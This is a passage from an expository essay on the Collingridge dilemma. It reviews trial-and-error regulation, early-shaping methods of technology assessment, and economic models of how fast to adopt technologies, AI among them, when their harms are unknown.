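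Collingridge wanted rival experts to do much of this work in the open, which risks deadlock. He hoped that opposing experts could move closer to agreement by appealing to background values they shared. Genus and Stirling reply that people often dispute those values too, and Liebert and Schmidt note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that experts talk at cross-purposes because they do not examine the values they take for granted. Corrigible decisions make deadlock less serious, because a government that can cheaply reverse a decision can act before the experts agree and use the results to settle part of the argument.

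People who are not recognised experts may be the first to notice an error. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, describe how American beekeepers found in the 1870s that new insecticides were harming their bees. Fruit growers were sceptical, although they needed the bees to pollinate their trees. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to spray only after their trees had finished blossoming, which cost almost nothing, and growers quickly adopted the practice.

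Arsenic insecticides of the same era also left residues in the soil. A farming magazine warned of the danger in 1891, but by the 1920s the soil in some orchards contained up to 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and growers struggled to keep young trees alive. So the same practice was easy to correct for one harm and very hard to correct for another. Yet spraying does well on all four of Collingridge's signs, because it needs no long construction, large units, heavy investment or special infrastructure. His signs suit building projects much better than chemicals. For chemicals, planners also need to ask whether a substance builds up and how long it lasts.

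### Mistakes too large to learn from

Trial and error is a poor method if the first error kills thousands of people or does permanent damage. Morone and Woodhouse argue that it works only if the effects of errors are bearable and clear evidence of them arrives fairly promptly. Many dangerous technologies meet neither condition. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate.

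Edward Woodhouse, an American political scientist who had worked for Lindblom at Yale, later joined Collingridge in writing about an improved method called "intelligent trial and error". His earlier book with Joseph Morone shows what it involves. They studied how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and two threats to the atmosphere, and found five strategies in use:

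1. Protect against the worst outcomes first, for example by containing the technology or banning its riskiest uses.
2. Err on the side of caution when deciding how much protection is enough.
3. Test the risks deliberately instead of waiting for accidents.
4. Learn from experience, and prepare to do so before errors appear.
5. Set priorities, since nobody can investigate every possible danger at once.

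Regulators then tighten or relax the protections according to what they learn. In Lindblom's version, nobody had to follow a strategy consciously. Morone and Woodhouse think this is too risky where errors could be catastrophic, so in their account regulators deliberately create conditions in which people can survive errors.

Their best example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s people feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and cause epidemics. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, prohibited six classes of experiment. It required physical containment and host organisms unlikely to establish themselves outside the laboratory for the others. Researchers then tested worst cases under controlled conditions. As results came in, the agency relaxed its rules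 in stages, until it had dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements. By the time of the book, scientists had carried out thousands of experiments with no known harm to health.

Nuclear regulators also began with containment, requiring a building that could withstand the worst credible accident. From about 1966, as reactors grew larger, regulators could no longer assume that the building would hold, so they concentrated on preventing accidents instead. Their rules tightened over the years, while those for recombinant DNA loosened. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the risks of genetic research being easier to contain and test. Larger reactors made containment less dependable, which also supports Collingridge's concern about unit size.

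Intelligent trial and error answers the objection only where containment or testing is possible. Nobody can contain a change in the global atmosphere, and Morone and Woodhouse accept that nobody can realistically simulate one in an experiment either. The method also works best when somebody suspects the danger at the start, as the geneticists did. A strong building can contain the results of an accident that its designers never imagined, but someone must first have seen enough danger to pay for the building.

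The method has had a limited academic following. In 1993, Woodhouse and Collingridge complained that incrementalism had not produced a lively research tradition. *Incrementalism: Dead yet Flourishing*, a later article on Lindblom's idea, quotes their complaint and calls the idea "a spent intellectual force", though one that influenced several generations of scholars.

### The price of staying small

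Large units usually produce more cheaply, so a society that insists on small ones may pay more for everything. In the power station example, the case for small units depends on the premium being only 20%. At 50%, they would cost £1,000 million more than the large station if all the expected demand arrived and save only £500 million if it fell short, so choosing them would risk the larger loss.

Croy doubts that anyone can do this calculation early enough. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a programme to monitor air pollution from cars. He argues that advising an engineer to choose the most corrigible design is useless if the cost of corrigibility is unknown. The certainty that mistakes will happen does not justify much spending either, since they might be rare or trivial. To decide how much to spend on corrigibility, someone must predict roughly how serious the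 mistakes will be.

Experience with large investments provides some of that prediction. *Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) accepts that economies of scale exist, but argues that big projects are so much more exposed to uncertainty that the losses outweigh the savings. It calls an investment "broken" when its ratio of benefits to costs is below 1. Suppose that each megawatt in use brings benefits worth £1.3 million. The large station has a ratio of 1.3 if all the forecast demand arrives, but 0.65 if only half does. The small units have a ratio of about 1.08 in both cases, so they are the worse investment if the forecast is right, but their benefits still exceed their costs if demand falls short.

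Ansar and colleagues support their theory with data on 245 big dams and conclude that such investments fail to deliver the efficiency their planners hoped for. This is useful evidence that planners should discount promised savings from scale. But data on big dams alone cannot show that many small projects would have provided the same water and power for less. The evidence also helps only with familiar kinds of project. Croy's objection still stands for a new kind of technology, where preferring low fixed costs limits the loss but doesn't show that limiting it is worth what is given up.

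### When the change is urgent

Some problems seem too pressing for small, reversible steps. Croy mentions the race to the Moon and the search for a cure for AIDS, where accepting less flexibility might be reasonable. Decarbonisation, the replacement of fossil fuels across an economy, is a harder case because it is urgent and very large. Genus and Stirling reply that small steps can sometimes add up to a transformation, but they do not explain how the steps would add up in time.

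Small units can be quicker to deploy as well as easier to correct. A factory can make millions of identical solar panels, a crew can install them in days, and each batch gives the manufacturer a chance to improve the next. The world now adds hundreds of gigawatts of solar power a year this way, and any country could change its plans within months. Speed and corrigibility are harder to combine in the rest of the system, because long transmission lines and new steelworks are large, slow to build and expensive however a country generates its electricity.

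When there is no time to try one approach after another, Morone and Woodhouse suggest trying several at once. In the Second World War, the managers of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did not know which method of enriching uranium would work, so they pursued several and adjusted as results arrived. A government could fund competing types of storage or low-carbon steel in the same way, though some of the money would go to types that fail. Trying several methods kept open the choice of how to make a bomb, but it did not make it easier to decide against having one. In Collingridge's terms, the technical decisions were corrigible, but the programme as a whole was hard to control.

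### Whether anything new could pass

Liebert and Schmidt worry that applying the criteria strictly might end the development of new technologies. That worry is reasonable if every technology must meet the criteria, since some certainly would not. In the 1980s, Germans argued intensely about whether genetically modified food and nuclear energy were reversible, and a strict rule could have excluded both.

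Collingridge's criteria make more sense as a way of ranking options, including the option of doing without a technology, which can also be a mistake. A small trial of something new often ranks well because people can abandon it easily, while expanding a technology that everybody already depends on may rank lower. Croy relaxes the criteria further, proposing that at least some of the alternatives under development should be corrigible. When people know almost nothing, he says, they have no reason to favour any path, so they should support a varied set. As they learn more, they can concentrate on the better ones. This would allow a country to build a few inflexible technologies, provided it did not rely on them alone.

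The criteria may be too permissive. The motor car of 1908 would have looked flexible by all four signs. Each car was a small unit, workshops built it quickly, buyers paid for cars individually, and they ran on existing roads. The car became hard to change because millions of people bought one. A society that assessed it only at the start would have approved it. To catch this kind of entrenchment, the society would have had to repeat the assessment as the number of cars grew, and be willing to slow the spread of a popular product before the harm was clear. Collingridge's demand for continuous monitoring covers the repeated assessment, but his criteria include no number at which to act.

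### Who bears the mistakes

Collingridge left open who counts as affected by a technology and how those people would gain any power. Genus and Stirling say he mostly analysed cases in which they had been absent. They also find that later approaches, including responsible innovation, have not solved the problem, because these still deal mainly with scientists, funders, officials and firms.

The gap affects Collingridge's criteria themselves. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the insecticide leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at a Texas factory that made it then developed severe ones. After the press publicised their illness, the agency quickly withdrew its approval and the factory stopped production. By Collingridge's criteria this was a fairly good result, because the response time was short and the control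 cost was low, even though the agency learned of its mistake through the workers' illness.

An error whose total cost is small for a society can still ruin a few people in it. One way to fix this is to count the losses of the most exposed group separately, and to give that group independent experts and the power to halt the work. This would extend the veto that Collingridge favoured to people who seldom have one. The beekeepers had no veto, but they had some influence because fruit growers needed their bees. The factory workers had to rely on the press, and people not yet born have neither source of influence.

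## The case for shaping a technology early

Advocates of early shaping think Collingridge underestimated how much can be known early. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Towards a prospective technology assessment*, argue that the dilemma arises only for someone trying to control the technology from outside. While they can still change course, the people inside a research programme already know what they are trying to achieve, which materials they use and which alternatives they have rejected. Liebert and Schmidt therefore call Collingridge's claim that harms show only after a technology has spread "only partly true".

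The proposal to shape technologies early predates the Collingridge dilemma. In 1947 the economist John Steelman, in a report to the American government, endorsed a suggestion that social scientists work "hand in hand with the natural scientists" to solve problems as they arose and prevent others. According to Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, scientists instead developed technologies, and assessors then advised politicians on how to cope with the results.

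Guston and Sarewitz accept that nobody can predict how a technology will develop. They compare the problem to preparing for hurricanes. Forecasters cannot predict hurricanes far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still reduce the damage. The comparison is limited because builders already know what hurricanes do to roofs, whereas people may not know what kind of damage to prepare for with a new technology. The case for early shaping therefore depends on what people can learn with its methods before any damage occurs.

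### Widening the design

Constructive technology assessment began in the Netherlands in the 1980s. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, Schot and Rip (1997) explain that it shifts attention from assessing a technology's impacts to widening the design process. Guston and Sarewitz identify three of its techniques: mapping the interested parties alongside the current technical options, running early experiments under controlled conditions, and arranging talks between innovators and the public.

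Suppose a firm is developing a new insecticide. Its chemists would normally compare compounds by how well they kill pests and how much they cost. An assessor would first list the compounds still under study and the people with a stake in them, including growers, beekeepers and the workers who will make the product. The firm would then try a few compounds on enclosed plots and discuss the results with these groups before choosing one. If the beekeepers ask how long each compound stays poisonous on blossom, the chemists can add this to their design criteria.

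In this example, the beekeepers raise a question that the chemists had no reason to ask, and the trial turns up some surprises while they are still small, all without anyone having forecast a harm. But a one-season trial will miss a compound that takes thirty years to build up in the soil, as the arsenic insecticides did. The method reduces ignorance about quick and local effects much more than about slow or global ones.

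### Following research as it happens

Guston and Sarewitz wanted to go further and attach social research to the laboratory from the start. Their real-time technology assessment combines four activities, which run at the same time and inform each other:

- **Historical comparison.** Researchers study how people responded to similar technologies. For artificial cells, they might look at organ transplants and at genetically modified organisms, whose medical uses met a different public reaction from their agricultural ones.
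- **Mapping.** They use publications and interviews to find out which laboratories are working on what.
- **Early warning.** They follow media coverage and survey the public to see how knowledge and attitudes are changing.
- **Assessment and choice.** Scientists and members of the public develop scenarios together and discuss which outcomes they want to encourage or avoid.

One of their examples comes from nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of atoms. Chemists had done preliminary work on artificial zeolites, crystals with tiny pores that might capture particular pollutants. In principle, someone could release the crystals into dirty air to clean it. Even without a forecast, we can see that people would worry about breathing them in. A survey could detect this worry before anyone tried the idea, and the chemists could then consider alternatives, such as fixing the crystals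 inside a filter.

Guston and Sarewitz propose a way to test whether deliberation changes the direction of research. Assessors work with a laboratory to write a first scenario, which members of the public and scientists then revise together. Interviews and diaries record whether the scientists go on to choose different research questions. If deliberation works, the research should move towards one of the revised scenarios.

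They also admit two difficulties. Nanotechnology was already too large and varied for one assessment to cover, so they proposed pilot projects. People also have little reason to attend meetings about a technology that does not yet affect them, and public concern about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms mostly came after these had reached the market.

Surveys are also limited because they measure what people worry about, which may differ from what will harm them. A public panel in 1930 would probably have welcomed CFCs, refrigerants that did not burn or poison people, because nobody then had reason to ask about the ozone layer.

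### Examining aims instead of consequences

The best-known framework for responsible innovation, which Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten published in 2013, has four dimensions. Anticipation means exploring a technology's possible effects, including unintended ones. Reflexivity means that researchers and funders examine their own purposes and assumptions. Inclusion means involving people who are not usually consulted. Responsiveness, in a definition Genus and Stirling quote, is the "capacity to change shape or direction" as values and circumstances change. The other three achieve little without responsiveness, because a project can hold excellent discussions without changing what it does.

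Liebert and Schmidt developed prospective technology assessment, which concentrates on purposes. Schmidt (2022) explains in *Technology and the future* that a project's consequences are hard to anticipate early on, but people can already examine its aims and promises. They can also study the underlying science to see whether it could deliver what the project's promoters promise. Participants, including the scientists themselves, then look for alternative directions.

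In nuclear fusion, signs that the technology would be inflexible could be recognised decades before anyone built a commercial plant. Liebert and Schmidt note that fusion researchers were implicitly working towards a huge plant, with an output of more than one gigawatt, that would supply constant power to a centralised grid. Such a plant would have large units, high capital costs and probably long construction times, which are all among Collingridge's signs of inflexibility. People could see this without knowing when fusion would work or what accidents it might cause.

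Schmidt's longer example is synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems. In 2010 the biologist and entrepreneur Craig Venter said that synthetic organisms might reduce the world's dependence on oil and capture carbon dioxide. Schmidt focuses instead on the ability the field is trying to use, which he identifies as self-organisation. If engineers succeed, their products will be highly autonomous and the risks will be hard to assess. An assessor can therefore learn early that a technology would be hard to control, even without knowing what it would do.

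Schmidt judges an aim using principles drawn from two German philosophers. The principle of preservation, from Hans Jonas, concerns whether the research could endanger the conditions of human life. The principle of unfolding, from Ernst Bloch, concerns what future people want and whether the research would help bring it about. Schmidt also considers consequences, because good intentions are not enough.

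The makers of the motor car in 1908 wanted to move people about conveniently, and no study of that aim would have revealed the harm from leaded petrol. Schmidt replies that many new technologies build on older ones whose problems people already understand. As with Croy's electric car, this helps least with the most novel technologies.

### What early engagement has changed

Nordmann doubts that anyone can shape the future as these methods require. A narrower question is whether the methods change research at all. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, report the largest coordinated test, in which ten doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities each joined two laboratories. The students observed the work and regularly went through a protocol with the scientists. For each decision, the protocol covered what opportunity had come up, what the scientists were considering, which alternatives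 they had and what outcome followed.

At the start, scientists often said they made no decisions. "We don't really make decisions around here", one laboratory director told a student. After an exercise with the protocol, a participant in the same study said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston found this change fairly consistently across the studies. It matters for the dilemma because people who do not notice they are choosing are unlikely to consider alternatives.

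*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes one pair of these studies. Schuurbiers studied eight doctoral researchers in molecular biology, four in Delft and four in Arizona. For twelve weeks he spent 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory with half of them. For comparison, he interviewed the other half only at the beginning and end. He asked why they wore gloves, whether they would repeat a test, and whether their research benefited society and whether it should. He found that the researchers he joined in the laboratory reflected more on how they did their research and on the values behind it.

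This is good evidence that conversation can make scientists more thoughtful, but much weaker evidence about its effect on technology. Only four people received the full treatment, the man who gave it also judged the results, and he set out to measure reflection. Doctoral researchers also have limited power over what their laboratories study. Schuurbiers himself thought such work would benefit from matching efforts in institutions and policy.

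A British project on climate engineering shows what can happen when the assessors have more power. SPICE, which started in 2010, investigated whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the Earth. Its engineers planned to test the delivery equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. Before they could go ahead, the funders required the project to pass a "stage gate", a review by an independent panel with five criteria:

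1. The team had identified the test's risks and made them acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had explained clearly what the project was for.
4. It had described possible future uses and arranged to keep them under review.
5. It had ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel accepted the plan on the first two criteria and asked for more work on the others. The funders postponed the test that September. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that had created a possible conflict of interest. The computer and laboratory work continued.

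Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten used SPICE as a case study for their framework. It suits their argument well because the test would have passed an assessment confined to its direct consequences. Spraying a little water would have harmed nobody, and the objections concerned the test's purpose and who might profit. But the stage gate was not solely responsible for the cancellation, since environmental groups were also campaigning against the test. Cancelling one experiment also did little to settle whether anyone would develop the technology.

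The sociologist Brian Wynne attributes a change of direction in research on genetically modified crops mainly to public controversy between about 1996 and 2004, which included activists destroying publicly funded field trials. He gives less credit to the social scientists who took part in the debate. In both this case and SPICE, research changed when somebody could stop it by withholding permission or cooperation, a power the students in the laboratories did not have.

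In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose to escape the dilemma by simulating future technologies and measuring how people behave with them. Their experiments on driverless cars collected more than 40 million decisions about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and they credit this line of research with informing policy recommendations and later legislation. They find its influence on the technology itself harder to evaluate, because companies seldom reveal how they use behavioural research. They also acknowledge that people today may not represent the technology's eventual users well.

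### When the main decisions lie elsewhere

Genus and Stirling object that public engagement often remains marginal while the key commitments are made elsewhere, sometimes earlier. By the time a panel discusses how to make a reactor acceptable, a ministry may already have chosen reactors over insulation. Engagement then affects how a society carries out its choice, but not the choice itself. Genus and Stirling see this pattern in European research policy, which made responsible innovation a theme of its Horizon 2020 funding programme. In their account, policymakers typically began with technologies that established interests were already pursuing, then looked for social problems these might solve.

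Early engagement can also help a technology's developers overcome resistance. Guston and Sarewitz recommend early warning partly as a way to avoid "conflict, opposition, and backlash". If a survey finds that people fear inhaling zeolite crystals, chemists can change the crystals, but a company could use the same survey to improve its advertising. Rahwan and colleagues include marketing among the influences on public perception that their experiments could study.

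Defenders can reply that these are faults in how organisations use the methods, and that engagement should start earlier, when funders choose between programmes. SPICE also shows that a review can affect a project that needs its approval. An exercise is probably a form of public relations, whatever its organisers intend, if they cannot say beforehand which findings would make them stop or change direction.

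Genus and Stirling want more accountability and less emphasis on reaching agreement. They want assessors to make disputes between experts and affected groups public, and to judge a technology by qualities that people can observe now, such as openness, flexibility and reversibility. These changes would bring early shaping closer to Collingridge's method.

### Whose values count

Inviting the public to help shape a technology creates a difficulty that scholars of responsible innovation have named the dilemma of "societal alignment". Research should serve the needs and values of the public, but there are many publics and they want different things. Even if everyone knew exactly what a technology would do, they could still disagree about whether to have it.

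Electricity prices that change by the hour, for example, reward households that can run appliances when power is cheap, especially those that can afford a battery or an electric car. People with fixed working hours or medical equipment at home may pay more. Engineers who regard householders' habits as a "barrier" to the new system have already decided that households should adapt to it.

Voting does not always resolve such conflicts. Suppose three equally large groups rank three designs:

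| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric car owners | Automatic control | Hourly prices | Flat price |
| People at home all day | Hourly prices | Flat price | Automatic control |
| Shift workers | Flat price | Automatic control | Hourly prices |

Two of the three groups prefer automatic control to hourly prices, two prefer hourly prices to a flat price, and two prefer a flat price to automatic control. Whatever the groups choose, a majority would rather have something else. If they vote on two designs and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

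The same person can also hold conflicting values. In the driverless car experiments, Rahwan and colleagues found that people answering as citizens wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as consumers they preferred cars that put their passengers first. A designer who consults the public will get different answers depending on whether the question leads people to think as citizens or as consumers.

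Schmidt does not expect discussion to end in consensus, but he thinks well-argued dissent can also be a sound basis for decisions, provided they remain reversible. The losing side can then reopen the question. This condition means that early shaping still needs the corrigibility that Collingridge recommended.

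## How fast to adopt when harms are unknown: the economists' models

Wide use makes a technology hard to change, but it is also how people discover its faults. British councils learned how a panel-built tower block behaves in a gas explosion only after tenants had moved in. Some people conclude that society should adopt new technologies quickly, watch for harm and pull back if it appears. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, takes this view of AI, saying that the only way to address its risks is "to ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

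Learning by use has to meet Morone and Woodhouse's conditions for trial and error: the damage must be bearable and the evidence must come promptly. People must also be able to trace the harm to the technology and stop using it at a reasonable cost. Economists have built models of how fast to adopt a technology when some of these conditions are in doubt. Their results differ, mostly because of different assumptions about whether society can learn without using the technology and how much it costs to stop.

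### Option value

Most of these models build on an idea from two 1974 articles. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, such as a valley that a dam would flood, without knowing how much people will later value it. Claude Henry studied irreversible investments more generally. All three economists concluded that a planner who only compares average costs and benefits will choose the irreversible option too often. A country can still build the dam next year if it waits, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. Waiting therefore has an extra value, called option value, because it keeps the choice open until more is known. Even planners who do not mind risk should count this value if they expect to learn more.

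In an example with invented numbers, a country is considering a new technology over two periods. Full adoption gains 10 a period with probability 0.7 and loses 20 a period with probability 0.3. Quitting after one period costs c, which is between 0 and 20 and corresponds to Collingridge's control cost.

If the country adopts now, it gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average in the first period and learns by the end of that period whether the technology is good or bad. It then continues if the technology is good, which adds 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the average gain, and quits if it is bad, which subtracts 0.3c. Adopting now is therefore worth 8 − 0.3c on average.

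The value of waiting depends on where knowledge comes from. If laboratory research will show by the second period whether the technology is good, even without adoption, the country can wait and then adopt only if it is. Waiting is then worth 7, so the country should adopt now only if c is below 3.33. Without new knowledge, waiting would be worth 1, so the option value is 6.

If knowledge comes only from use, a country that waits learns nothing, and waiting is worth 1. Adopting now is worth at least 2 even when c is 20, so waiting is never best. But the country could run a trial at one tenth of full scale. If the trial reveals the truth, it is worth 0.1 + 7 − 0.03c = 7.1 − 0.03c, which is more than full adoption is worth once c exceeds 3.33.

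| Choice now | c = 0 | c = 3.33 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt fully | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Wait, and knowledge arrives anyway | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait, and knowledge comes only from use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run a trial at one tenth scale | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |

The trial looks excellent, but only under two favorable assumptions. The first is that a small trial reveals everything. If it instead has only a one in ten chance of detecting an existing harm, and the country expands when it detects nothing, the trial is worth only 1.7 − 0.003c, less than full adoption at every value of c up to 20. The second is that a tenth of the use does a tenth of the harm. If the trial could do the full damage of 20, as the escape of a dangerous organism might, it would be worth 1.7 − 0.03c, again less than full adoption at every value of c up to 20.

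A trial also needs a real decision at the end. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies choosing whether to deploy an AI system, pilot it or wait. It cites an older warning that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful choice still to make. By that test, a government that runs a trial it could not politically stop has no option and has already started adopting the technology.

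### When knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended the case for waiting to a whole economy. Their model has many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If it does, some of the sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for instance, might find it impossible to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

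Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive. Every year that passes without a disaster makes society more confident, according to the equation

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The number of sectors using the technology does not appear in this equation, so society learns equally fast whether everyone adopts or nobody does. The case for going slowly depends on this assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman chose it for simplicity, but they also think it is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

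A sector should switch to the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are the rates at which they improve. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the harm it would do there after a disaster, η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is what the sector gains now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster happens and the sector can't switch back. The bracket is what society would then lose: the old technology's output, plus any harm in excess of the new technology's output. As μ falls and the new technology improves, more sectors meet the condition, starting with those where the harm would be smallest.

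For an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20% and its average arrival time at 20 years. Half of the sectors using the technology would be trapped, and the harm would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Working through their equations with these figures gives the following path, as long as no disaster occurs:

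| Year | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Best level of adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Best level if it improves by 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption starts very slowly and then accelerates. Surprisingly, after the early years, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. One reason is that they assume harm grows with a technology's capability, so a disaster involving the faster-improving technology does more damage. The other is that when output is growing quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

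The second result holds only if the harm after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits in each sector. When the harm is smaller than the benefits, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The dates in the table are also only as reliable as the inputs, and the 20% is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The model gives a good reason for gradual adoption under its assumptions, but it is weak evidence for any particular timetable.

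Without regulation, firms would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the harm. If a firm bears γ of the total harm δ, a yearly tax of μλη(δ − γ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) would correct its decision. The tax would have to differ by sector, and a government may be unable to calculate it for each one. A single tax for all sectors would delay adoption but not change the order in which sectors adopt, so a very harmful use might still come first. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for a democracy and still profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without a disaster.

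### When knowledge comes only from use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed the assumption about learning. The model that Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, sets out has two periods. In the first, society adopts a share x of the technology. Each unit brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is greater than b. The chance of discovering an existing harm in the first period is also x. If society discovers nothing, the probability of harm falls from μ to

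μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

Full adoption therefore settles the question, and no adoption teaches nothing.

Suppose first that society can reverse its decision at no cost. The best choice is then either full adoption or none. Full adoption is better if

μ < (1 + w)b / (d + wb),

where w is the weight given to the second period. (This follows from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft, which prints the denominator differently.) With the numbers from the earlier example, b is 10 and d is 30, so a harmful technology yields −20. If both periods count equally, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below one half. Without any learning, the limit would be one third. At a 40% chance of harm, for instance, society loses 2 on average in the first period, but gains 6 in the second because it continues only if the technology is safe.

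With Gans's payoffs, partial adoption is the best first step if adoption cannot be reversed and society can learn about the harms. At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption would do more good than harm on average even without learning, but a society that can learn should start with about 58%, because it can expand adoption later but cannot undo it. At a 35% chance of harm, adoption would do more harm than good on average, so a society that could not learn would do without the technology. A society that can learn should adopt about 46%, to find out whether its pessimism is justified.

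Gans compares these results with those under "lab learning", Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that knowledge arrives without anyone using the technology. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with having no way to learn. A planner is optimistic if adoption without learning would do more good than harm on average.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
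| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

*Economic Policy*, the journal that published the paper, concludes in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* that the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" when people can assess harms only in the real world. That is fair for reversible technologies. But under the model, an optimist should still adopt irreversible ones more slowly, and people who want to adopt quickly are usually optimists.

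Gans's practical advice is more cautious. In his newspaper commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he accepts that AI's unintended consequences will probably be difficult to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His model does not really support small experiments, because it gives a trial with 5% of users only a 5% chance of finding the harm. The advice makes sense if small trials reveal more than the model assumes, which is quite likely for many harms.

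### Whether learning requires deployment

How well laboratory testing works varies from harm to harm. Gans expects it to work for things that behave in much the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs and building materials, and to work less well when people change their behaviour in response. A chatbot may at first make students harder to assess and less motivated, but later give them a personal tutor. A short test of a social media algorithm may find nothing wrong, although the algorithm changes how people behave once millions of them use it.

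The chance of learning something from a release also depends on the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that this chance is (n/κ)^α for a release to n users, where κ is the number needed for certainty and α is less than 1. If α is one half and κ is the whole population, a test on 1% of people has a 10% chance of being informative and a test on 25% has a 50% chance. Each additional user adds less to the chance than the one before, which favours limited trials. Small trials are less likely to reveal rare harms, however. If a product seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one injury. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 people.

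*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for side effects that become visible only after a technology has been in use for long enough. Adopting such a technology quickly exposes more people without bringing the evidence forward by much. For instance, spraying more orchards with arsenic in the first year would hardly have revealed the build-up in the soil any sooner. The argument for learning by use is therefore strongest for harms that appear quickly and that people can undo. It is much weaker for the harms that mainly worried Collingridge, which appear slowly and come from technologies that are hard to give up.

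### Which line of research to support

Society can also influence which technologies are available to adopt. Collingridge advised keeping alternatives in working order, and Gans's adoption paper also supports research on several designs in case the leading one proves harmful. A second model, in Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), complicates that advice. It has two designs, A and B, and a fixed number of scientists who can work on either. Some sectors are better suited to A and others to B. Successful research raises a design's quality by one step, worth Δ. People find out whether a design is harmful by using it. The harm, if there is any, is greater than Δ but less than 2Δ, so a harmful design is worth using only after two steps.

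Suppose that A has advanced one step and proved harmful, while B has not advanced and nobody knows whether it is safe. Gans finds that a planner should still put more than half of the scientists on A if the chance that B is harmful exceeds (H − Δ)/H, where Δ is the value of a step and H is the cost of the harm. Gans calls this "doubling down". It makes sense because another step would make A worth having despite its harm, whereas B might turn out to be harmful too. If a step is worth 10 and the harm costs 12, the threshold is only about 17%.

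If the harm is 18, the threshold rises to 44%, and once the harm outweighs two steps of quality, nobody should use a design they know to be harmful. Doubling down therefore makes sense only if the harm is moderate and further research can outweigh it. Gans also assumes that the harm stays the same size as the design improves, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it grows with capability. If it does grow, another step may make matters worse.

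Gans then ranks four policies for a technology known to be harmful. A ban on research comes last, because existing versions stay in use. A ban on adoption does better, and a tax equal to the harm does at least as well as the adoption ban. Making those responsible pay afterwards for any harm that occurs does at least as well as the tax, because it also makes them consider harms that might occur. Gans accepts that very large harms strengthen the case for bans. The ranking depends on sectors being free to switch designs between periods, so the model leaves out most of what Collingridge meant by entrenchment.

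### Rules for regulators who know less than firms

Guerreiro and colleagues disagree with Gans about liability. They assume developers sincerely believe their products are safer than the regulator thinks. A developer who expects no harm expects to pay no damages, so liability does little to restrain the most optimistic developers. A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew each developer's beliefs, but developers would have reason to misreport them.

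They recommend a procedure with two stages:

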